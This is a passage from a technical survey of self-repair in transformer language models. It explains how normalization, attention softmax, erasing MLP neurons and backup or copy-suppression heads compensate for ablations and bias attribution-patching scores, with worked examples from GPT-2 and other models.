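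The curvature correction and Guided-AP can at best reproduce this ranking. GradDrop raises the first head's score only slightly. If the linear score is accurate and all the compensation comes from one later layer, the first head's GradDrop score in a 36-layer model is (0.5 + 34 × 0.2)/35 = 0.21, while the second head's is still 0.30.

Tests of these methods can't reveal the problem either. If later layers fully compensate for a component, its measured effect is small, so the tests count a small score as correct and a large one as a false positive. The score can be large when later components respond only to a large change, because the gradient misses their compensation and the score stays close to the direct effect.

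Rushing and Nanda think that self-repair often does limited practical harm. Researchers looking for a circuit mostly need to know whether a component matters, and a few components matter far more than the rest. A component with 100 times the typical effect still shows 30 times the typical effect after 70% repair. This argument is reasonable for averages over ordinary text, where repair is usually partial. It is weaker for components near the cutoff for counting as important, and weakest on narrow tasks, where later layers can compensate fully or even overcompensate. In Pythia-1B, the ablated heads had added 0.8 logits in favour of the correct name, but the model did slightly better without them. Anyone who saw only the total effect would conclude that those heads had been working against the correct answer.

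An easy safeguard is to compare each component's direct effect with its total effect, since a direct effect much larger than the total is a sign of compensation. But this misses compensation for heads that affect the output only through later heads. If another head supplies the same information after such a head is ablated, the ablated head's direct and total effects will both be close to zero. Rushing and Nanda call this a strong limitation of their study, which measured only the repair of direct effects.

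## What does the compensating: normalization, attention, neurons and heads

Researchers have traced self-repair to several parts of the model: the final normalization, the attention softmax, MLP neurons that oppose earlier components, and attention heads that change what they attend to. The gradient at the clean activation includes the response of some of these parts but not others. When it includes the response, the linear score accounts for the compensation, though not always accurately. Otherwise, the score stays near what the component being scored contributes to the intact model and overstates the effect of a real ablation.

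### The final normalization

Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to the stream's norm (its length as a vector). Rushing and Nanda found that this division does some of the compensating, though they had expected attention and MLP layers to do nearly all of it. An ablation usually shortens the stream, which lowers S, so everything that remains is larger after the division.

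Write r for the final stream and u for the direction that raises the correct token's logit, so that logit = (r · u)/S. Suppose that no attention or MLP layer follows the ablated head, and that the ablation changes the head's output by Δh. The new logit is ((r + Δh) · u)/S′, where S′ is the new factor. On the original scale, the head's direct effect changes by (Δh · u)/S. Subtracting the old logit from the new one gives

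change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

Take a token with a logit of 10, a head whose direct effect falls by 0.5, and a ratio S/S′ of 1.02:

change in logit = 0.02 × 10 + 1.02 × (−0.5) = 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31.

With a fixed scale, the logit would have fallen by 0.5, so the normalization repairs 0.19. A 2% change in scale has this large an effect because it applies to the whole logit, which is 20 times as large as the head's contribution.

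This kind of repair only makes the model more confident in what the rest of the stream predicts, without restoring any information that the head supplied. Rushing and Nanda measure logits relative to their average, so the rescaling leaves an average logit unchanged and lowers a below-average one.

They suggest that the stream shrinks because components often write in similar directions, especially when a head strongly predicts the right token and other components predict it too. Removing one of several aligned vectors shortens their sum. A replacement taken from unrelated text is unlikely to point the same way, so it doesn't restore the length.

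The size of the effect depends on the replacement value. Rushing and Nanda ablated one last-layer head of Pythia-160M and looked at the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest. The ratio S/S′ was above 1 on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another head in that layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been increasing it. Only the normalization could have caused this, since nothing else follows the last attention layer in this model.

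In the example above, a 5% drop in the norm (S/S′ = 10/9.5) is enough to stop the logit from falling. Rushing and Nanda observed drops of around 5% when they ablated a single last-layer head. Zero ablation isn't always the most disruptive choice, and for one head in GPT-2 small the three replacements changed the scale by similar amounts.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that, across models, normalization makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers. Their discussion also describes this figure as a share of the *self-repair*, but their calculation divides by the direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and the model restores 0.3 in total, 0.15 of it through normalization, then normalization makes up for 30% of the direct effect but half of the self-repair. They point out that, because they capped each token's value, the average could partly reflect a minority of tokens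 on which normalization restores more than the head contributed.

The ordinary gradient includes the effect of normalization repair because the backward pass goes through the division. In the worked example, S falls by 1.96%. If the norm changes steadily during the patch, the gradient predicts −0.5 + 10 × 0.0196 = −0.30, close to the true value of −0.31.

Some methods *freeze* the normalization, treating S as a constant in the backward pass. The linear score in the example is then −0.5, which is the head's contribution before any rescaling and excludes the 0.19 of repair. That may be an improvement for someone who wants to know what the head contributes, but the frozen score looks 61% too large compared with an ordinary patch. The comparison is fair only if the experimenter also holds S fixed during the real ablation, which Rushing and Nanda suggest as one way to keep the model closer to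 its normal state.

### The softmax inside attention

An attention head scores each earlier position, and the softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The head's output is the weighted sum of the value vectors at those positions. Lowering one score therefore shifts weight to other positions. If their value vectors are similar to the one that lost weight, the output barely changes. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, which introduced the scoring method GIM, calls this attention self-repair.

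Its example has three positions with attention weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and values 1, 1 and 0, so the output is 1. Lowering either of the first two scores far enough moves that position's weight to the other, and the output stays at 1. Only lowering both moves the weight to the third position and brings the output to 0.

The gradient shows the same behaviour. Let s_k be the weight on position k, and let g_k be the change in the metric per unit of weight added there. The derivative of the metric with respect to the score of position j is

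s_j × Σ over k ≠ j of s_k (g_j − g_k).

Each term compares position j with a position that loses weight when j gains it. If all the positions with substantial weight have the same g, their terms are zero, and the remaining terms are tiny because they have tiny weights. Here too, the effects cancel, because a higher score increases one position's contribution and decreases the combined contribution of the others by the same amount.

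For a change to a single score, this near-zero gradient is right, since a real patch would also do almost nothing. The trouble starts when a patch changes several scores together, as replacing the head's query can. Suppose that the weights are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, with the same values as before, and that a patch lowers scores by 10:

| Scores lowered | True change in output | Linear estimate |
|---|---|---|
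| First only | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| First and second | −0.99 | −0.10 |

The linear estimate for the joint change is a tenth of the true size. Kramár and colleagues recompute attention weights exactly for queries and keys, which would give the correct value. But this correction doesn't help with an earlier component that affects the output through these attention scores, because the estimate for that component still uses the ordinary gradient through the later softmax.

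GIM instead changes the gradient by recomputing the softmax at a temperature of 2 (dividing every score by 2 first) during the backward pass only. This flattens the weights in the example to 0.467, 0.467 and 0.066, so the comparison with the third position counts several times as much and the gradient no longer nearly vanishes. The change is meant to approximate the effect of changing all the interacting scores at once. The paper motivates this with Pearl's example of a firing squad. If two soldiers shoot a prisoner, stopping either one alone would not save the prisoner, but it would be odd to conclude that neither is responsible.

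However, GIM makes the estimate for a single score worse. Lowering only the first score in the example changes the output by just −0.01, and GIM moves the estimate further from that value. The GIM paper acknowledges that the right choice depends on which scores a change would affect, and that GIM assumes it would affect all of them.

GIM also makes two changes unrelated to the softmax. It freezes the normalization, and it halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that both depend on the same input. For example, suppose the input is 3, the query is 4 × 3 = 12 and the key is 5 × 3 = 15, so the attention score is 12 × 15 = 180. Setting the input to zero removes 180, but the linear estimate is 3 × (4 × 15 + 12 × 5) = 360, because it counts the change once through the query and once through the key. Halving corrects this double counting. But if a component affects only the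 query, the original estimate is already right and halving makes it wrong.

Attention self-repair seems to be common. The paper looked for it among the most important 1% of attention weights, counting cases where at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and nearly equal values of g. It found cases in every input, between 65 and 1,200 on average depending on the model and dataset. In the cases it plotted, ablating the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of ablating each separately.

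GIM also does well at finding circuits. A public benchmark tests how well the highest-scoring connections reproduce a model's behaviour. On the measure that keeps the signs of the scores, GIM averaged 2.13, compared with 1.56 for the best competing method that could run on every task and 0.93 for plain attribution patching of connections.

These results are weaker evidence for the softmax correction than they appear. The paper also tested GIM without each of its three changes in turn, on the related task of finding which input tokens matter. One measure is how far the model's prediction falls without the top-ranked tokens. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, this measure was lower by 0.30 without the halving, 0.12 without the normalization freeze, and only 0.01 without the softmax correction. These relative effects could be different for circuits, but most of GIM's advantage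 may come from the changes that don't address attention self-repair.

For single components, GIM usually makes the estimates worse. Zhang and Wang compared its scores for attention heads with real patches on 13 combinations of model and task, and GIM was significantly less accurate than plain attribution patching on 12 of them. On indirect object identification, GIM's error on the five most important heads was 55% in GPT-2 small (18% for plain attribution patching) and 31% in Llama-3.1-8B (20% for plain attribution patching). The exception was a year-comparison task in GPT-2 small, where GIM reduced the error from 44% to 41%.

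Zhang and Wang don't take this as a reason to reject GIM, since accuracy for circuits and accuracy for single components are different goals. This explanation is plausible because building a circuit removes many connections at once, including those that would have compensated for one another. When only one head is patched, all the others can still compensate, but GIM removes much of that compensation from its estimate.

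### MLP neurons that stop erasing

McGrath and colleagues found that late MLP layers often counteract what earlier layers wrote, and do so less after an ablation. Rushing and Nanda call this reduction *anti-erasure*. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the two together add 0.3. Ablating the head removes its 1.0, but the neuron also stops subtracting 0.7, so the logit falls by only 0.3. This repair of 0.7 doesn't require any component to do anything new.

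To find out which neurons compensate, Rushing and Nanda ablated a head just before the final MLP layer of Pythia-160M. They selected the 2% of tokens on which that MLP layer compensated most, and for each token they picked the neuron whose contribution rose most. On most of these tokens, the neuron had been lowering the correct token's logit and lowered it less after the ablation. The layer as a whole was usually raising the logit, so measuring only the whole layer would have hidden this erasure.

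A few neurons can account for much of the repair. In more than 40% of cases in Llama-7B, a single one of the 11,008 neurons in the final MLP layer made up for at least 10% of the ablated head's direct effect. A few neurons also made large contributions in GPT-2 small and two Pythia models.

The neurons that compensate can differ from token to token. In Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda listed the ten neurons that compensated most on each token, and no neuron appeared on more than 16% of the lists. They observed informally that the same neurons often recur within a prompt but change between prompts. They suggest that each of these neurons may suppress a particular group of related tokens, so which neurons respond would depend on what the ablated head was predicting.

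The selection method makes the pattern look somewhat cleaner than it is. Picking the neuron whose contribution rose most favours neurons that started out negative, because they have more room to rise. Some apparent anti-erasure would therefore show up even if the ablation disturbed the neurons at random. Rushing and Nanda's definition guards against this in principle, since it requires that the earlier component cause the later one's opposition, which excludes cases where a third component drives both.

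They also say that sparse anti-erasure is only part of what happens in the layer. They estimate that about 60% of the neurons hardly change. The other 40% change by small amounts in both directions, and these changes largely cancel but are considerable in total. The combined repair from the top neurons can therefore exceed the repair by the whole layer. In Llama-7B, typically only the top neuron was an erasing one.

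The gradient reflects anti-erasure because an erasing neuron is already active in the clean run, but its accuracy depends on how the neuron responds to the head's signal. If the neuron always subtracts 70% of the signal, the gradient is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, and the linear score of −0.3 is exact. If instead the neuron does not respond to the first 0.5 of the signal and subtracts 1.4 times the rest, it still subtracts 0.7 in the clean run, and the true effect of the ablation is still −0.3. But the gradient is now 1 − 1.4 = −0.4, so the linear score is +0.4, and the head appears to oppose a token it actually supports.

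### The indirect-object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) first reported self-repair by attention heads in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The paper studies how GPT-2 small does indirect object identification, the task of finishing a sentence about two people, such as Mary and John, with the right name. The model gives the right name the higher logit in 99.3% of cases, and the logit difference between the two names averages 3.56. The paper describes the model's method as finding all the names, discarding the one that occurs twice and outputting the other.

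They worked backward from the output. First they found the heads with the largest direct effects on the logit difference, then the heads that influence those, and so on. The resulting circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads:

| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | L2H2, L4H11 | Record at each position which token came before |
| Duplicate-token | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | Detect that a name has occurred already |
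| Induction | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | Detect the same thing with the help of the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | Steer the name movers away from the repeated name |
| Name mover | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | Attend to the other name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | L10H7, L11H10 | Attend to the same name and write against it |
| Backup name mover | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | Contribute noticeably once the name movers are gone |

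(L4H11 is the head whose linear score Zhang and Wang found to be far too low. They describe it as a duplicate-token head, but Wang and colleagues found that it attends mainly to the previous token.)

The name movers give the correct name 59% of their attention on average. To test whether these heads copy whatever they attend to, Wang and colleagues passed the internal representations of 1,000 names through each head's weights and checked which tokens the output favoured. For the name movers, the name itself was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The negative name movers passed the same test with the sign reversed, so they lower the logit of whatever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues guess that this helps the model avoid very confident mistakes.

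They then ablated all three name movers, replacing their outputs with averages over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5%, even though these heads are the main source of the right answer. Even a perfect estimate of this joint ablation would therefore make the heads that copy the answer look as if they hardly matter.

Two groups of heads compensated. The negative name movers opposed the correct name less, and one of them, L10H7, began to support it. Other heads that had contributed slightly to the answer became its main source. Wang and colleagues classified eight of these as backup name movers, choosing those that changed the logit difference by more than 2% and weren't already in another class.

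Four of the eight heads resemble the name movers in what they attend to and write. Two others attend to both names equally and copy both. L11H2 favours the wrong name, and L9H7 attends to the repeated name, but its output lowers that name's logit.

Not all of the backup heads can be responding to the ablation. L9H0 and L9H7 are in layer 9, alongside two of the name movers and before the other, so ablating the name movers changes neither their inputs nor their outputs. Their measured influence can still change, because Wang and colleagues count effects that pass through later MLP layers as direct, and because the ablation also changes the final normalization. But the label "backup" fits them less well than it fits the heads in layers 10 and 11.

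### Copy suppression

The behaviour of the negative heads has a fairly detailed explanation. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied L10H7 on ordinary web text and found that it does much the same job there as on sentences about Mary and John:

1. Earlier components predict a token that has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love" again.
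2. L10H7 detects this prediction in the residual stream and attends back to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which makes the correct answer, "war", more likely.

The head's weights fit this account. For 85% of the vocabulary, when L10H7 attends to a token, that token is among the ten it suppresses most. For 96% of the vocabulary, when the stream predicts a token, the head attends most strongly to that same token. McDougall and colleagues then removed everything the head does except suppressing attended tokens that the model was already predicting. What remained accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's output. This test isn't very selective, since it also preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads, but L10H7 scored highest.

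Copy suppression leads to self-repair. If an experimenter ablates the heads that predict a name, the residual stream no longer contains that prediction, and the negative heads have nothing to suppress. McDougall and colleagues confirmed the connection by replacing only what the negative heads receive from the name movers. Before the replacement, the negative heads attended mainly to the correct name. Afterward, they attended about equally to both names.

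To measure how much repair this explains, they ablated the name movers and recorded each later head's contribution to the logit difference before and after. A head's share of the repair is the change in its contribution divided by the sum of the changes:

share = (after − before) / Σ over later heads of (after − before).

The two negative heads together accounted for 39% of the repair. That is a large share for two heads, but the figure comes from one task in one small model, and the rest of the repair happens through other mechanisms.

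The backup heads respond to the name movers in the opposite way. When the name movers copy a name, the backup heads attend to it *less*, and when the copying stops they attend to it more and copy it themselves:

| Head type | Attention to the name once the name movers are gone | What the head writes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Falls | Lowers the name's logit | Less opposition |
| Backup | Rises | Raises the name's logit | More support |

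It isn't clear what signal the backup heads respond to. McDougall and colleagues removed the part of the name movers' output that points along the correct name's logit direction (the prediction itself) and left the rest of the input to later heads intact. Most backup heads hardly changed, so something else in the name movers' output must be suppressing them. Even the negative heads depend partly on this other signal, so the three steps above leave out some of what controls them.

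The negative heads also compensate for each other. When L10H7 suppresses a token, the residual stream predicts it less strongly, so L11H10 suppresses it less. Ablating L10H7 leaves the prediction in place, so L11H10 becomes *more* active and suppresses it instead.

McDougall and colleagues found heads with the signature of copy suppression in GPT-2 medium as well as GPT-2 small, and weaker instances in Pythia models. The Pythia models were trained without dropout, which is further evidence that this form of self-repair doesn't depend on dropout.

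How well the gradient registers the response of a head depends on where its attention starts. By the softmax formula, if a head places weight p on a name and the rest on positions that don't affect the metric, the gradient of that weight with respect to the name's score is p(1 − p). Suppose that ablating the name movers changes the score by 3 in each case:

| Head | Weight before | Weight after | True change | Gradient's estimate |
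|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, score falls | 0.60 | 0.07 | −0.53 | −0.72 |
| Backup, score rises | 0.02 | 0.29 | +0.27 | +0.06 |

The gradient overstates the negative head's response by about a third, because its attention weight can't fall below zero and falls more slowly as it gets close. It misses nearly four-fifths of the backup head's response, because the gradient is almost zero for a head that barely attends to the name in the clean run. The four backup heads that already behave like name movers in the clean run presumably start from a higher weight, so the gradient should capture their response better. A name mover's linear score can therefore be too low or too high, depending on which kind of later head compensates more.

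## Constant opposition or a response that switches on

Later components can offset an ablation in two ways. Some always oppose the ablated component, so their opposition shrinks when its signal disappears. Others do nothing in the intact model and contribute only once the signal is gone. A gradient describes how the intact model responds to very small changes, so it reflects constant opposition but can miss a response that switches on.

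### Two toy functions

McGrath and colleagues illustrate the two cases with a toy model that has a single input u. An early component outputs x, which equals u unless someone intervenes. A later component outputs f, and the model's output is y = x + f. Two functions f leave y unchanged when an experimenter sets x to 0:

- Erasure: f = −x.
- Self-repair: f = 0 as long as x = u, and f = u otherwise.

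Before and after the ablation, y is 0 with erasure and u with self-repair. In both cases the total effect is zero and the later component's output rises by u, so the compensatory effect is the same too.

In the intact model, the eraser writes −u and the self-repairing component writes nothing, but a later component's output there is not enough to tell which kind it is, because it can have other inputs. Suppose f = u − x, with u arriving by a separate route. This function is 0 in the intact model and u after the ablation, like the self-repair function, yet it subtracts x all the time. One ablation measures f at only two values of x, and many different functions agree at both.

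Comparing many prompts doesn't distinguish the two explanations either. McGrath and colleagues found that the compensation for a layer often rises linearly with the layer's direct effect. The self-repair function would also produce a straight line, because its response and the early component's contribution are both u.

The gradient distinguishes constant opposition from a response that switches on. For f = −x and f = u − x, the gradient of y is 1 − 1 = 0, so the linear score is correctly zero. The self-repair function jumps as soon as x moves away from u, so it has no true gradient there. Backpropagation would treat f as a constant 0, which gives a gradient of 1 and a linear score of −u, although the true effect is zero.

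### A smooth version

Real models have few such jumps, but a steep curve causes the same problem. Let an ablation move x from 1 to 0, and compare two later components:

- Counterweight: y = x − 0.7x
- Switch: y = x + 0.7σ(20(0.5 − x)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ rises from 0 to 1 as z goes from clearly negative to clearly positive. In the clean run, z is −10 and the switch adds almost nothing. After the ablation, z is +10 and it adds 0.7. The counterweight behaves like the neuron that always erases 70% of a head's signal, so the gradient of y is again 0.3. For the switch, the gradient at x = 1 is

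1 − 0.7 × 20 × σ(−10) × σ(10) = 1 − 0.0006 ≈ 1.0.

| | Counterweight | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| Output before the ablation | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Output after the ablation | 0 | 0.70 |
| True total effect | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Linear score | −0.30 | −1.00 |
| Linear score with the later layer dropped | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| GradDrop score in a 6-layer model | 0.44 | 1.00 |

The linear score correctly predicts the effect of ablation for the counterweight but overestimates it by more than a factor of three for the switch. The correct measure of what the early component writes in the intact model is −1.00 in both cases, and only the switch's linear score gives that value.

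GradDrop recovers that direct effect for the counterweight in the one pass that drops the later layer, though averaging over all passes dilutes it. For the switch, the linear score stays at −1.00 in every pass, while the true effect is −0.30. If nothing responded to the early component, the score would also be −1.00 in every pass, but the true effect would be −1.00. Distinguishing these two cases therefore requires a real ablation.

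Kramár and colleagues correct for saturated attention, where the flat part of the curve comes right after the patched node and the score is too small. Here the flat part belongs to the compensating component, and the score is too large. Zhang and Wang's one-step curvature correction hardly changes the score, which is still −0.99, because the curve is flat at x = 1. Using five steps gives −0.40, since they pass through the steep part of the curve.

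The switch is also hard to find from its own score, because its output is near zero in the clean run and changing it there appears unimportant. Gong and colleagues show more generally that measurements of single units in the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component.

Moving x by degrees shows more than removing it outright. The table gives the rise in the later component's contribution since the clean run:

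| x | Counterweight | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.175 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0.25 | 0.525 | 0.695 |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The two agree at both ends and at the halfway point, so they can be told apart only at the quarter points.

### The dose scale

Ahmad and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The models had to judge statements true or false, and each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. The metric was the margin between the logits of the right and wrong verdicts. In each model, one or two neurons, which the paper calls the core, accounted for much of the verdict. Replacing these neurons' activations with those from the partner statement lowered the margin by 53–57%.

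To vary this signal by degrees, Ahmad and colleagues defined a dose λ. Let m be the midpoint between a core neuron's activations on the two statements, and let Δ be its activation on the partner minus its activation on the clean statement. Setting the neuron to the value v gives the dose

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so that m = 3 and Δ = −2:

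| Value given to the neuron | Dose | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | +1 | Leaves the clean run unchanged |
| 3 | 0 | Removes the difference between true and false |
| 2 | −1 | Inverts the signal |
| 0 | −3 | Pushes it three times as far from the midpoint as the partner's value |

The last row is an ordinary zero ablation, which injects a strong signal for the wrong answer even though it appears to delete the neuron's signal. Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average, but the dose was as large as 5.1 in absolute value on some pairs in the experiment, because Δ is small when a pair's two activations are close together. For resample ablation, the dose depends on the prompt that supplies the replacement. Another true statement gives about +1, which changes little, and a false one gives about −1.

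At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured a later unit's contribution E. They gave the unit the activation it takes on the partner statement, with the partner's core neurons moved by a matching dose, and recorded how far the margin fell. A positive E means that the unit supports the right verdict. Their hypothesis, the affine law, is that E follows a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ.

The constant "own" is the unit's contribution when the core carries no signal, and γ is the slope. A unit with a negative slope is a counterweight, and one with a positive slope is a relay, which passes on the core's signal. In Mistral, the counterweight L31.n8773 (neuron 8773 in layer 31) has an own value of −0.393 and a slope of −0.398. By the fitted line, it lowers the margin by 0.79 in the clean run but does not lower it when the signal is inverted.

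A counterweight can also look dormant, as f = u − x does in the toy model. Another Mistral neuron, L24.n4907, has an own value of +0.095 and a slope of −0.093. Its fitted contribution is almost zero in the clean run and rises to 0.19 at full inversion. Someone who measured it only before and after an intervention might conclude that it had switched on.

### Evidence for the affine law

The experiment covered 81 units in layers after the core. Most were MLP neurons, and the rest were directions in the outputs of attention heads or MLP layers. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 units, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes indistinguishable from zero, and six narrowly missed the threshold for significance.

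These counts don't show that the responses were proportional, because the test concerned only the slope. A response that switches on also has a slope if its contribution is higher at one end of the range than at the other. The evidence about shape comes from two extra doses, +½ and −½, which Ahmad and colleagues ran after fitting each line to measurements at +1, 0 and −1. The lines explained 65% of the variance in the new measurements for Mistral, 80% for Gemma, and about 90% for Llama and Qwen.

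Adding the half doses was useful because a straight line would fit the toy switch perfectly at the first three doses but miss it by 24% of the switch's range at the half doses. The median miss in the experiment was 9%, so most of these units don't behave like a sharp switch in the middle of the range.

A gentler switch is harder to rule out. If the toy switch had a steepness of 5.5 instead of 20, with its height adjusted to keep the true effect at −0.30, it would deviate from the line by only 9%, but its linear score would still be −0.75. So a response can be close to a straight line overall but have a very different slope in the clean run, where attribution patching takes its gradient.

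The real responses do curve. A quadratic curve through the same three doses predicted the half doses with about a sixth of the line's squared error. Ahmad and colleagues regard the curvature as small, partly because adding a quadratic term βλ² changed the slopes by only 0.6–2.5%. But the doses are spaced symmetrically around zero, so even a large quadratic term would hardly change the fitted slope. The slope in the clean run is γ + 2β, which can differ a lot from γ. When Ahmad and colleagues predicted the clean run from the other four doses, the median error was 18% of the range, twice as large as for the inner doses.

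Averaging could also hide responses that switch on. Each line describes a unit's mean response over 478 to 598 pairs of statements. If the unit switched on abruptly at a different dose for each pair, and these thresholds were spread evenly over the range, the mean would be a straight line even though the gradient would miss the response on almost every pair. The prompts all share one template, which makes so wide a spread less likely, but the averages can't rule it out.

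Outside the range from +1 to −1, most responses depart from the fitted line and eventually flatten out. One Mistral neuron, L31.n13669, first becomes more responsive. On true statements, its contribution rose by 0.46 between the clean run and full inversion, then by 1.70 over the next step of equal size. Its fitted line predicted the half doses no better than a constant. This neuron looks more like a switch whose threshold lies beyond the activations that natural prompts produce.

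Ordinary ablations often fall in that region. In GPT-2 small, mean ablation of the name mover L9H6 gave a dose outside the range on 40% of prompt pairs, compared with 8% for L9H9. Even if the affine law holds exactly for natural activations, it may not hold in a typical ablation study.

### The heads in GPT-2's name circuit

Ahmad and colleagues chose 81 units whose weights promote or suppress words connected with truth or falsity, such as "true", "fake" or "illusion". They made this choice before measuring how the units respond, which is a strength. But it favours units that directly promote or suppress words for the verdict, and the experiment covered few of these, including only 22 of the 6,310 in Qwen. The ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays is therefore weak evidence about the model as a whole, as the paper acknowledges.

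A second test used components that other researchers had picked. Ahmad and colleagues took the circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, made pairs of prompts with the two names swapped, and treated the name movers L9H6 and L9H9 as the core. Seven of the ten heads they could test in layers 10 and 11 followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. The copy-suppression head L10H7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13.

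L11H10, the other negative name mover, had a curved response and depended on the core mostly through L10H7. When Ahmad and colleagues moved L10H7 along with the two name movers, L11H10's response became nearly straight and its slope almost quadrupled. McDougall and colleagues had already found that L10H7 and L11H10 compensate for each other.

The evidence is less convincing for the backup name movers. Of the six heads in layers 10 and 11 that Wang and colleagues gave this label, four had small negative slopes, and L10H1 and L10H6 showed no measurable response. The count of seven also depends somewhat on analysis choices. With a different reference value, all ten heads had reliable slopes. When the clean run was left out of the fit, two of the heads lost significance, and a head in layer 8, which the core can't affect, gained it.

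The intervention may explain why the backup heads barely responded. Exchanging the names changes which name the name movers copy, but they still copy a name, even at full inversion. McDougall and colleagues found that most backup heads respond to something in the name movers' output other than the prediction of the correct name. If that something is a signal that a name has been copied, it would barely change across the dose scale, and a head that activates only when it disappears would stay inactive at every natural dose.

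Gupta and colleagues found further evidence that backup heads and copy-suppression heads respond to different things. Ablating the heads that retrieve the name made selected backup heads contribute more. But when the researchers removed only the retrieval heads' direct input to the backup heads, the increase disappeared or became a slight decrease. Copy suppression did depend on the direct input. The backup heads apparently respond to some wider change in the model's computation, so a line fitted to one signal's direct influence wouldn't explain their response.

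### One mechanism or several

Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single clear explanation. Ahmad and colleagues argue that it does have one: the intact model already contains a fixed response to an earlier signal. They attribute much of the noise to the ablations. A replacement drawn from another prompt changes the signal by an unknown amount, so the same unit with the same slope can respond strongly in one run and hardly at all in the next.

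This is a plausible explanation for some of the variation between tokens. It also fits Rushing and Nanda's study, where some heads contributed less after reading their own output and the reduction was roughly proportional to the amount added. The weights offer some support as well. In all four models, units whose input weights line up with what the core writes tend to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. But the alignment doesn't predict whether a unit is a counterweight or a relay, and a switch would also need input weights that detect the core's signal.

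The two papers appear to disagree sharply about the final normalization. Rushing and Nanda's estimate of its share was around 30%, whereas Ahmad and colleagues put it at 4.5% or less. But they measured different things:

| | The 30% estimate | The 4.5% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Replace a head's output with its output on unrelated text | Exchange or exaggerate the core's true/false signal |
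| What normalization changes | The correct token's logit | One later unit's contribution |
| Share of what | The ablated head's direct effect | The total change in that unit's contribution |
| Cases | Each head's top 2% of tokens, with shares capped between 0% and 100% | Three units, one each in Llama, Gemma and Qwen |

The 4.5% comes from a Qwen neuron that lowered the margin by 2.86 in the clean run. At the most extreme dose, −7, the residual stream grew, so normalization scaled every contribution by 0.89. Rescaling alone would change the neuron's contribution by (0.89 − 1) × (−2.86) = +0.31, out of a total rise of 6.94. Within the natural range, the share due to rescaling never exceeded 0.6%.

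Deleting a component usually shortens the residual stream, but exchanging its values doesn't have to. Ahmad and colleagues accept that normalization contributes to self-repair after deletions and that their limit doesn't apply to deletions. This is hard to reconcile with a single explanation for self-repair, since most studies of it have used deletions.

The responses were also small, which is another reason for caution. In Gemma, the strongest counterweight restored 17% of the lost margin on true statements at full inversion and 25% on false ones. In Llama, the steepest slope was only −0.032, although inverting the core's signal lowered the margin by about 2 logits. A straight line may describe these small responses well without explaining most of the compensation that other researchers have measured. The main experiment also covers only one task, with a one-word answer, and nobody has tested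 whether the same units have the same slopes on other kinds of text.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as a mechanism. Rushing and Nanda list the parts of the model that compensate, and there are clearly several. Ahmad and colleagues describe the form of the response, which could be the same in neurons, heads and even the normalization. Both could be right if many different parts respond in proportion to the signal they receive. There is good evidence that some parts do, especially L10H7 and the neurons with steep slopes, but it is too narrow to show that they all do.

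Ahmad and colleagues say that the general claim would be false if a component had almost no connection to the signal in the intact model and became active only after the ablation. They concede that their experiments don't rule out such a component.

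## Backup components that matter only after another is removed

Ahmad and colleagues can't rule out a dormant backup, a component that has no effect on the output while some primary component is present but has a substantial effect once the primary is removed. Real backups are rarely this extreme, but this case shows what measurements on the intact model can miss.

### Two components, either of which is enough

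Let a primary component A and a backup B each output 1, and let the model's output be

y = A + B − A·B.

This is a smooth version of logical OR. It equals 1 if at least one of the two outputs 1, and 0 if neither does.

| Ablated | A | B | y | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Ablating A or B alone has no effect, but ablating both destroys the output. The derivatives of y are 1 − B with respect to A and 1 − A with respect to B, so both linear scores are zero in the intact model, where A and B both output 1. GradDrop doesn't change this, because it blocks a layer only in the backward pass. A still outputs 1 in the forward pass, so B's derivative stays at zero whichever layer is blocked.

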